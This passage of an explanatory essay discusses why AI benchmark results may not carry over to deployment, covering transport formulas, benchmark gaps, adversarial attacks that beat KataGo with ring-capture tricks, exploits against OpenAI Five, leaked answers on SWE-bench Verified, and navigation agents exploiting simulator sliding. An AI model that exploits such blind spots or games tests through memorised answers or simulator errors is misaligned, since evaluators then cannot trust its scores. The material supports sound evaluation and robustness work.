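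Task length is an AI counterpart. A computer can count the words in a task description, but somebody has to read it to see how vague it is, so testers may be tempted to use length instead. Suppose that in the test the vague tasks tend to come with long, rambling descriptions. In the shop, staff write "checkout broken again" for the vague ones and explain the clear ones at more length. For 100 tasks in each setting, the invented agent's results would be:

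| | Test | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 70 clear, 5 vague: 87% solved | 10 clear, 50 vague: 48% solved |
| Long descriptions | 10 clear, 15 vague: 60% solved | 20 clear, 20 vague: 65% solved |

A tester who reweights by length takes the test's scores, 87% on short descriptions and 60% on long ones, applies the shop's mix of 60 short and 40 long, and forecasts 76%. The true figure is 55%, so the correction removes only 4 of the 25 points of error.

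The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Another shop might have the same 80/20 mix of clear and vague tasks as the test, but use a form that pastes the customer's order history into most complaints, so that 90% of the descriptions are long. If the agent ignores the order history, it will solve 80% of the tasks, as it did in the test, but reweighting the test results by length would give an estimate of 63%.

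In a selection diagram, the shop with terse staff needs marks on vagueness and length, because its mix of tasks and its way of describing them both differ from the test's. The shop with the form needs a mark only on length. A person who read twenty complaints from each shop would probably know which diagram is right, but no statistical analysis of lengths and scores will show it.

### When the agent changes the variable

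In Pearl and Bareinboim's remaining example, *Z* is a biological marker that stands between the treatment and the disease. The drug changes the marker, and the marker affects the disease. Patients in the new population respond to the drug with different levels of the marker. If that is the only difference, and nothing else influences both who takes the drug and their marker levels, the formula becomes

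P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x).

The weights are now the marker levels among people in the new population who take the drug, rather than among everyone there.

The size of a code change works in a similar way. Suppose that 90% of the agent's small changes last, meaning that the fault doesn't return, but only 60% of its large ones do. In the test, 80% of its changes are small, so 84% last. In the shop's records, where people made almost all the changes, 70% are small. Weighting by the records gives a forecast of 81%. But the shop's code is old and tangled, and only 40% of the agent's changes there are small, so the correct forecast is 72%. The shop can count large and small changes within a week, long before it knows which repairs have lasted. The method is most useful when, as here, the final outcome is slow or expensive to measure. It also applies to other steps between the agent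 and the result, including what users do with its output.

Doctors call a marker like this a *surrogate endpoint* when they use it in place of the outcome they care about. Pearl and Bareinboim note that once cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and the population changes. If developers trained agents to keep their changes small, the 90% figure might stop holding, because a small change would no longer indicate an easy repair.

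Deployment can also alter the tasks themselves. *Across the Boundaries*, a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel that Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, gives a similar example from a Malaysian village. An irrigation project let the villagers grow two rice crops a year, and at first rich and poor both gained. But two crops left little time between harvests, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. A correct account of the village before the project would not have predicted this effect. At the shop, staff may write their complaints less carefully if they know an agent will read them. If this raises the share of vague tasks from 70% to 85%, the forecast falls from 55% to under 48%, even though the shop measured its mix of tasks correctly the month before.

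### When the scoring rule differs

A repair counts as a success in the test if the software tests pass, and in the shop if no customer reports the same fault within 30 days. *Y* therefore gets a mark that no set of weights can remove, because the *y* in P(y|do(x), z) is a different event in each setting.

One score can be converted into the other if we know how they are related. If three quarters of the changes that pass the tests satisfy customers, and none of the failing ones do, the forecast that 55% will pass becomes a forecast that about 41% will satisfy customers. The three-quarters figure has to come from people judging a sample of the actual work. They should judge clear and vague tasks separately, because whoever wrote the tests for a vague task had to guess what the customer wanted.

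### When the test has no such tasks

The transport formula needs a success rate for every kind of task in the deployment. If the test contains no tasks of some kind, it gives no rate to reweight, and the agent's overall success can only be placed within a range. Suppose that 40% of the shop's work is of a kind missing from the test, such as deciding what to build next, and that the agent would solve 55% of the other work. Its overall success could be anywhere from 33%, if it fails at all the missing work, to 73%, if it succeeds at all of it. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that extra assumptions can support further conclusions, for instance the assumption that a relationship runs in only one direction. If everyone at the shop accepts that the missing work is at least as hard as the vague tasks, the agent will solve at most 40% of it, and the top of the range drops to 49%.

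Benchmarks appear to leave out a large share of work in general. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks they involve. A language model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 occupations have at least one covered task. They include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

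Mercor has a commercial interest in that figure, because it makes benchmarks and says it hopes to help fill the gaps. Its choices also push the figure up, as it largely acknowledges. It included only 29 of the existing benchmarks. It capped the number for any one group of occupations and left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, so some work that AI does easily may look uncovered. The figure also depends on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task. But even if the true figure were half as large, benchmarks would still miss almost half of working time.

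Other problems point the opposite way. O*NET is incomplete. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. Five prompts is also a very small sample, so an agent that gets all five right could still have a true success rate of 60%.

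The gaps are also systematic. Mercor found that benchmarks concentrate on occupations with large total wages. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. A court choosing an agent for its clerks might rely on the lawyers' score, but that would mean leaving a mark out of the selection diagram without evidence that the two jobs are alike in that respect.

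### Whether anyone knows enough to draw the diagram

Most critics accept the mathematics but object to how much it assumes. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright stress that a cause usually needs *support factors* to work. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if the wiring is faulty or something flammable is nearby. Paying parents to send their children to school raises attendance only where there are schools. *When randomization is not enough* (2026), an article about heart drugs, draws on Cartwright's work and compares a drug to a seed, which can become a tree only in fertile soil. The average effect in a trial therefore depends on how common the support factors were among its participants, and a trial can succeed without revealing what those factors were.

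AI tests supply many support factors so reliably that they are easy to overlook. For example, the agent gets a working copy of the code, permission to run it, and a bug that actually exists. If the shop's agent has no password for the payment system, it may be unable to fix any payment faults, and reweighting by vagueness won't show this. Someone could add access as another variable in the diagram, but only after thinking of it.

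In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a comment on Deaton and Cartwright's work, Pearl (2018) welcomed their objection to giving such trials special status but was puzzled by how they described the alternatives. The two sides are closer on support factors than that suggests. A mark is meant to flag a support factor that differs between settings, and Deaton and Cartwright are right that no one can learn from the experiment where to put the mark.

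In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi (2019) makes the sharper objection that reweighting deals with only one of three ways in which settings can differ. It can handle different amounts of some variable, but not cases where the variable has a different effect or the causal connections are different altogether. In his example, extra teaching helps pupils in one school but harms them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. In a simple version of his equations, the effect of a treatment is *b* + *gW*, where *W* is the amount of the other variable and *g* is how much each unit of it changes the effect.

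Suppose an agent saves programmers 10 minutes per bug, plus 5 minutes for every page of documentation about the code. The test has two pages per bug, so the agent saves 20 minutes. The shop has six, so reweighting predicts a saving of 40. But if the shop's documentation is years out of date, each page may waste 5 minutes instead, and the agent would then waste 20 minutes per bug. A forecaster who didn't know to mark the outcome as working differently in the shop, and so used the formula anyway, would get a precise forecast that was wrong by an hour per bug.

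Finding out whether a result carries over may require the answer that the test was supposed to provide. One has to show that the target works in the same way, but anyone who knows that much about the target no longer needs the experiment. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. In the extreme case, data from the target alone are enough to compute the result, which Pearl and Bareinboim then call "trivially transportable". In *What's successful extrapolation*, Khosrowi (2021) turns the circle into two demands on a method of extrapolation. It should not need too much supporting evidence, and the original experiment should still contribute something to the answer.

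Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where the settings are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. They could not ethically give aflatoxins to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice broke the poison down very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. This made the rat the better model, and researchers could reach that conclusion without tracing the whole process by which the poison causes cancer in humans.

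Khosrowi doubts that this helps much with policy. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so the researchers could look for traces of the process. A government considering a new programme has no such traces, and Khosrowi suggests that it may need qualitative evidence as well as statistics. A shop choosing an agent has no traces either, but it can give the agent a copy of its code and last month's complaints. Within a day, its programmers could see whether the agent finds the right part of the code and reproduces the fault. This trial wouldn't show how the agent would do over six months, so the shop still has a use for the test.

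Differences nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. If some unlisted cause of success differs between the test and the shop, it belongs in the diagram as a mark on *Y*. Anyone who uses the transport formula therefore assumes that no such cause exists, and test results alone can't prove that assumption.

### How to test the assumptions

The main advantage of stating an assumption this exactly is that people can check it. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* (2025), a review of medical studies that use these methods, describes one such check. In 2019 Webster-Clark and colleagues compared the death rate in the control group of a bowel cancer trial, whose patients had received the standard treatment, with that of similar patients in routine care. Since everyone had received much the same treatment, a large gap after correcting for the groups' known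 differences would show that something else differed.

The shop can run the same check with its programmers in place of the control group. Suppose programmers solve 95% of the test's clear tasks and 80% of its vague ones. With the shop's mix of tasks, the formula predicts they will solve about 85% at the shop. If the records show that the shop's programmers, who are just as good, solve only 60%, a mark is missing from the diagram, and the agent's forecast of 55% is probably wrong too. A match between the records and the prediction is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out differences that affect only the agent. For example, every programmer may know the payment password when the agent doesn't.

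Testers can also vary a suspected cause on purpose. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for experimental researchers, recommends assigning the suspected factor independently of the treatment and then projecting the results onto the target population. To apply this to the agent, testers could write every task in four versions: clear and short, clear and long, vague and short, and vague and long. Giving the agent a randomly chosen version of each task would show whether length or vagueness causes the failures.

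Different studies can supply different terms of the formula. A public benchmark might supply the success rate on clear tasks, a study of freelance work the rate on vague ones, and the shop's own records the mix of the two. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) proposed taking from each study only the part that carries over. He criticised the usual practice of pooling studies by weighted averages as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas." Bareinboim and Pearl also proved that, for any selection diagram, their algorithm finds a transport formula whenever one exists. If it finds none, we need new data or a further assumption, because better statistical methods will not help.

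The formula also shows which figure most needs checking. In the shop's forecast, a 10-point error in the success rate on clear tasks changes the result by 3 points, the same error in the share of vague tasks changes it by 5, and the same error in the success rate on vague tasks changes it by 7. The 100-task test also measured the success rate on vague tasks worst, so a tester with time for another fifty tasks should make them all vague.

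## Check whether success depends on the test's own conditions

Adding more vague tasks to the test will improve the forecast only if the agent solves them using resources it will still have at the shop. The test's bugs may come from public code whose fixes the agent read during training, or the testers may have given it a search tool that works only on that code. The success rate for each kind of task would then be accurate for the test, but reweighting those rates would still give a wrong forecast. Games offer well-studied examples because researchers can replay a game thousands of times and change its conditions.

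### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo is a free Go program, released in 2019, that plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses both to explore likely continuations before it moves. It learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the moves the exploration favored, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

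Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could query the network for KataGo's likely reply in any position and plan around that. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

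The first attacker exploited the way a game ends, which is when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without lookahead, to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Without lookahead, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. The ordinary KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. It lost 36 of 50 when it examined ten million positions per move. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

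Both attackers lose to amateurs. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The attackers had practised only against KataGo, and their moves work only if the opponent overlooks the threat, which an amateur does not. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Ranking systems by test score assumes a single scale of strength, but no such scale can represent this loop.

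People can also play the ring attack without help from a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players used the method against four more Go programs.

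In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games began from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two defences of their own. For the first, they trained KataGo for nine rounds against an attacker that they retrained each time. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might judge large groups badly.

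| Repair | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against retrained attackers | 512 | 81% |
| The same, with a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

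The repairs helped somewhat, since attackers now win less often and need more training, but some still needed only about a twentieth of the compute that had gone into the defender. The 91% attacker used a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. All the others used rings again, in shapes that a human player would find no harder to handle. Defending against any one known attack took few resources, but the defence did not work against the next variation.

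Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the flaw, because changing the type of network did not remove it. KataGo trained only against itself, so its opponent had the same blind spot and hardly ever punished the mistake. KataGo is still strong against normal opponents. Many people, including professionals, used it as a sparring partner for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the flaw. A Go club that wants a strong practice partner can therefore rely on KataGo's results, but they don't show that it would be safe to offer a cash prize to anyone who can beat it.

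The same distinction matters for the shop's refund agent. Suppose it handles 99 of 100 kinds of request correctly and wrongly pays out on the last. If all kinds are equally common, it errs on 1% of requests. A fraudster who discovers the faulty kind will send only that kind, and the agent will err every time. The transport formula averages the success rates P(y|do(x), z) over the kinds of task *z*, but an opponent who can choose *z* reduces the agent's overall success rate to the lowest of these rates that he can find.

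### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that learned the game through the equivalent of 45,000 years of self-play, beat the world champions 2–0 in a restricted version. Berner, Brockman and colleagues describe the setup in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The match used 17 of the usual 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let one player control several units at once. The system received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading a screen, and hand-written scripts decided the order in which its heroes bought items.

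The limit on heroes probably mattered. OpenAI (2019) spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes. It reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but it was not learning fast enough to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI thought it could fix this. The result is therefore evidence that the system could beat champions at the 17-hero game, but much weaker evidence about the full game.

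An earlier rule change had removed extra couriers that OpenAI Five relied on. In its first public matches, every hero had an invulnerable courier that kept delivering healing items, and the system developed a style of constant attack that depended on these deliveries. OpenAI then switched to the normal single courier for each team. After six days of training under the new rule, the system lost two close games to top players, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). OpenAI did not attribute the losses to the courier change. The opponents were also much stronger than before, and a third party had picked the heroes, so two games were not enough to tell which change made the difference.

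To find out whether people could exploit the final version, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It played 7,257 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, but without them the rate is still 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games.

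One team won ten games in a row, which would almost never happen if every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning, so this team had found a method. According to ONE Esports, the players avoided the big group fights at which the system excelled, attacked along separate lanes, and used invisibility, which the system handled badly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. That is somewhat reassuring, but four days of human play is a much less thorough search for exploits than the thousands of processor-days spent training the ring attacker.

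Before the public matches began, OpenAI was pleasantly surprised to find that OpenAI Five could play alongside people without further training, although all its previous teammates had been copies of itself.

### Games the system was not built for

KataGo and OpenAI Five each learned one game. In 2026 Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argued that AI still could not learn an unfamiliar game in perhaps tens of hours, as a good human player can. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can fail when only the colours or positions on the screen change. Planning systems need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games do not provide. Language models do badly at new games, and when they do well at famous ones, they often rely on software written for that game to interpret its state, manage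 the model's memory and carry out its moves. Togelius and colleagues add that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, and that models are good at it because they have had so much practice.

The claim that language models cannot play new games is out of date, at least for puzzle games like those in ARC-AGI-3. These games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and even the goal. When the set launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, which fitted the claim. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 98%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

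The same list shows that a score on one test can be a poor guide to performance on a similar one. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, two points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 2.55%, about 97 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

Results from another unfamiliar game show whether the gains extend beyond ARC-AGI-3. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. The models received the rulebook and played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the games counted, and Epoch encouraged the models to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores did not improve with practice and stayed far below an experienced human player's 20 out of 21. The models also experimented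 very little. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck may be worth twice as many points as the worst, but every model used one broad type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

Newer models also do much better on this game. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, Epoch AI has observed models playing better than the median human on average and occasionally as well as the best. Practice for one test can't easily explain progress on both ARC-AGI-3 and an obscure board game. But higher scores don't show that the models now learn from experience. They may simply start out better, which accounted for all of the previous year's gains on this game.

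Part of a score may be due to the test set-up rather than the model. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports two results for that model on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this set-up lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. With OpenAI's own adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, the model scored 99.9%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

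This adapter contains no knowledge of the games, unlike software that reads the map of one game. A customer who gets the same adapter can reasonably rely on the 99.9% figure, but one who connects the model to another system should use the 62.7% figure. Epoch's strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers was specific to that game. The original guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 points out of 21, although a later, more detailed one helped more. A score with the guide measures how well a model follows an expert's advice, so it is relevant to a company only if the company has an expert who can write such advice.

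Togelius and colleagues argued that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. They may be right, but success at new games doesn't show that an AI can cope with the real world, because those games still have fixed rules, a restart button and a score.

### Leaked answers and practice for the test

The best-known case of a test that developers outgrew is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and requests from public Python projects. A model received the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden software tests then checked its changes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed the tasks. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

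Many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Since OpenAI had picked tasks that a model had trouble solving, the rate for the whole set is presumably lower.

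Models had also seen some of the answers. To find out what three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remembered, OpenAI had another model question them for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original repair or exact details of it. Google's model needed only a task's identification number to do so. These results don't show how many answers had leaked.

Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting good work, while remembered answers raise them by earning undeserved passes. At least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that ceiling, one of the few ways to gain more points is to already know details that the tests require but the tasks don't state. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and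 in one case its written reasoning included when the project had introduced an option that the task did not mention. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken (Ganhotra 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that covers faulty tests, unstated requirements and checks for leaks. He notes that OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged to be broken.

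Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing the answers, for example by having it practise on thousands of other bug reports with hidden tests. An agent that gets better at repairing bugs this way will probably repair more of the shop's bugs too, provided that their descriptions are equally clear. It may be no better at deciding which complaints deserve attention. Leaked answers don't help outside the test, so a buyer would like to know how much of a score comes from them and how much from practice, but the score alone doesn't show this.

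### The same test for systems with different training

In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues more generally that a benchmark supports a claim about an ability only once somebody has validated it for the system in question. His reason is that the same score can mean different things for systems with different *optimisation histories*, meaning systems that developers trained and tuned in different ways.

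For example, a person who beats Go professionals has certainly learned to notice when an opponent is about to capture a large group, because anyone who improves by playing many different people has to learn that early. KataGo beat professionals without having learned it reliably, because it had improved differently. Brooks made a similar point about judging machines the way we judge people, but Schmon's argument also applies when we judge one machine by another, including two versions of the same model.

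A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the history can matter. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model can or cannot repair bugs in unfamiliar code. A capable model has a 90% chance of scoring above 80% on some test. An incapable model has only a 5% chance if it has never seen the answers, but a 60% chance if it has. After a score above 80%, the probability that the model is capable is

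0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 95% without exposure to the answers, and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% with it.

Schmon likewise treats *saturation*, when the best systems all score near the maximum, as evidence about whether a test still measures what it used to. People usually take it as a sign that the field needs a harder test. He illustrates his view with three older benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and programming, and proposes that new benchmarks come with a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions behind the claim the benchmark is meant to support.

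In practice, many differences in training will not matter, and evidence from one model can carry over to a similar one. If it couldn't, benchmarks would be nearly useless, because every new model has a new training history and people use benchmarks to avoid studying each model separately. But someone still has to identify which differences matter. For a set of public bug reports, the obvious one is whether the model's training data included the fixes, which outsiders usually can't find out.

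### Checks, and what they can miss

One easy check is to change something that should make no difference. At the shop, testers could rename files or reword complaints and see whether the agent still succeeds. If they change something that does matter, such as the courier rule in Dota 2, they also need a comparison, such as programmers or a second agent facing the same change, because a lower score may only mean that the task has become harder for everyone. Testers can only try the changes they think of, however, and apparently nobody had thought to try rings against KataGo in three years of public use.

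Fresh items deal with leaked answers. If a model remembers the answers to a share *l* of the old items and solves the others at its true rate *s*, its score on the old test is

*S* = *s* + *l*(1 − *s*).

If the old and new items are equally difficult, a model that scores 80% on the old ones and 70% on the new ones would have remembered a third of the old answers. But equal difficulty is hard to arrange. In the ImageNet retest, scores fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder.

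*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep producing new test items. The researchers had a language model rebuild 100 popular phone and computer games, with people correcting the results, and kept 90 of the games private. The best of seven models, all from 2025, reached 8.5% of the median human score. People can also invent new variants of each game, and a new game takes only about half an hour to make. But a rebuilt game has much the same rules as the original, which a model may have read about at length. New items of a familiar kind therefore help detect memorized answers, but they don't remove the advantage a model gets from practice on similar items.

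For claims about behaviour, and wherever somebody stands to gain from a failure, the shop needs to test against an opponent that adapts. It could pay people to try to trick the refund agent, let them see how it responds, and have them try again after every repair. If they fail, though, they may not have been skilled enough. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker that won just 4% of games against the ninth-round version of KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which suggested that the repair had worked. But a different attacker won 42% against the same version, even though KataGo was examining sixteen times as many positions per move.

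Removing helper software is a poor test of a system's other skills if the system never learned to do the helper's job. Without its scripts, OpenAI Five could not have bought items properly, and the resulting defeats would have revealed little about its skill in a fight. Removing helpers one at a time can also hide a dependence. If a search tool and a written guide both lead an agent to the right file, removing either one changes nothing, and you have to remove both to see that the agent depends on them.

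Reading the record of what the system did also helps. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Reading the record also showed that GPT-5.2 remembered the release notes. But a model can use a remembered answer without writing that it remembers it, so finding no sign of memory is weaker evidence than finding one. The shop can reduce that risk by testing agents on bugs from its own private code, as long as no AI developer has trained a model on that code.

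## Measure the simulator against the physical world

The shop's private code runs much the same on a tester's computer as on the live site. But before a robot can practise in a simulator, somebody has to describe how floors, cameras and motors behave, and that description is never quite right. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a system's performance in a simulator and its performance in the physical setting the simulator imitates.

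Researchers can study this gap unusually cleanly because the robot has the same goal and scoring rule in both settings, and often the same software. The remaining difference is in how actions lead to results. A selection diagram shows this difference as a mark on *Y*, which no reweighting can remove. Several groups have also published bridging studies.

### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

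Simulators often get contact wrong. A real robot that bumps into a wall usually stops, but many simulators let it slide along the wall, which feels smooth to a person playing a video game. Builders of simulators often guess an object's friction and weight from its material. Simulated depth cameras tend to be perfect, so they don't reproduce the errors real ones make with mirrors and television screens. Rendered rooms don't look quite like photographs, and real motors respond late and parts wear out.

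A hand-written controller may never run into these errors. A learning system tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, so an error that raises the score tends to end up in what it learns. We can write

simulated score = real score + simulator error.

Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors are random and independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the behaviour with the highest simulated score will score about 16 points too high. Longer training searches through more behaviours, so it can raise the simulated score without improving the real one.

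### A scanned room and six homes

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found navigation systems doing this. They set up three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a lab, scanned each with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator that had just hosted a public competition. Nine trained systems drove the same routes in the room and in its simulated copy, for a total of 405 runs in each. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

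With settings close to the competition's, nearly every system almost always reached its goal in the simulator, but success in the room varied widely. The Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was only 0.18. This was partly due to restricted range again, because the simulated scores were bunched near 100%. A second score, which gives less credit for reaching the goal by a detour, correlated at 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of systems still ranked in opposite orders in the simulator and the room.

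The systems had learned to drive into obstacles at an angle and slide along them, which the simulator allowed. The scoring software then measured a straight line from the start of the step to its end, even if that line went through a wall. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements, without retraining the systems. At the best setting, the correlation between simulator and room rose to 0.84 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and only 5 pairs of systems changed order between the two. Based on the path scores listed for each system, the average difference between simulator and room also fell, from 14 points to 5.

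These figures probably overstate the agreement a little, because Kadian and colleagues picked the setting that best matched the results from the same nine systems in the same room. That setting had no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as told, so they suspected that their model of the error was wrong. The original simulator had already ranked the right system first on the path score, though by only one point, and the adjustment increased that lead to six.

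*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three designs for a robot that had to find objects such as a couch or a toilet in six homes it had never seen. The classical design builds a map and sends the robot to the nearest unexplored spot. The modular design builds the same map but uses a learned component to predict where the object is likely to be. The end-to-end design uses a neural network to turn what the robot sees directly into movements.

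| Design | Success in the simulator | Success in the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The order is the same in both columns, but someone who relied on the simulator would have thought that the choice hardly mattered.

The last row also compares two different versions of the end-to-end design. The version that scored 77% in the simulator failed all ten of its runs in a trial home, so Gervet and colleagues sent a different one to the six homes, which had scored only 48% in the simulator. They had tried four versions in the trial home:

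| End-to-end version | Simulator | Trial home (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 30% |

The better a version did in the simulator, the worse it did in the home. Ten runs are too few to prove this reversal, because if versions 1 and 4 were equally good, version 4 would still get all three successes about 10% of the time. But the drop from 77% to 0% is far too large to be luck, and the reversal has a plausible cause. Versions 1 and 2 recognised objects with a component trained on simulated images, and when Gervet and colleagues gave such a component real images, its accuracy score fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The modular design avoids much of this problem because its learned explorer takes only a coarse map as input, and a map of a real home looks much like a map of a simulated one.

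The modular design's scores, 81% in the simulator and 90% in real homes, are close partly by coincidence. More than half of its failures in the simulator happened because it misidentified objects, often because poor 3D scans had made them unrecognisable. Misidentification caused no failures in the real homes, where five of the six failures came from the depth camera. In a home with many mirrors, the depth camera might fail often enough that the two scores would no longer be close.

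### Tuning the simulator to the robot

One remedy is to measure the real machine and adjust the simulator until it behaves the same way. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for robot arms and called the result SIMPLER. They tested policies, the trained programs that choose a robot's actions. These policies had been trained on recordings of real robots and were run in the simulator only for testing, so they could not have learned its mistakes. Li and colleagues wanted the simulator to rank policies correctly, not to reproduce their success rates.

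Their procedure had three main steps:

1. Replay recorded commands from the real arm in the simulator, and measure how far the simulated gripper strays from the real one. The error is the average distance between the two positions, (1/*T*) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′‖ over *T* moments, plus a similar term for rotation.
2. Search for the joint stiffness and damping that make this error smallest, then search again in a narrower range. With the untuned settings, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up using the same commands.
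3. Put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, and colour the objects and the arm to match real images.

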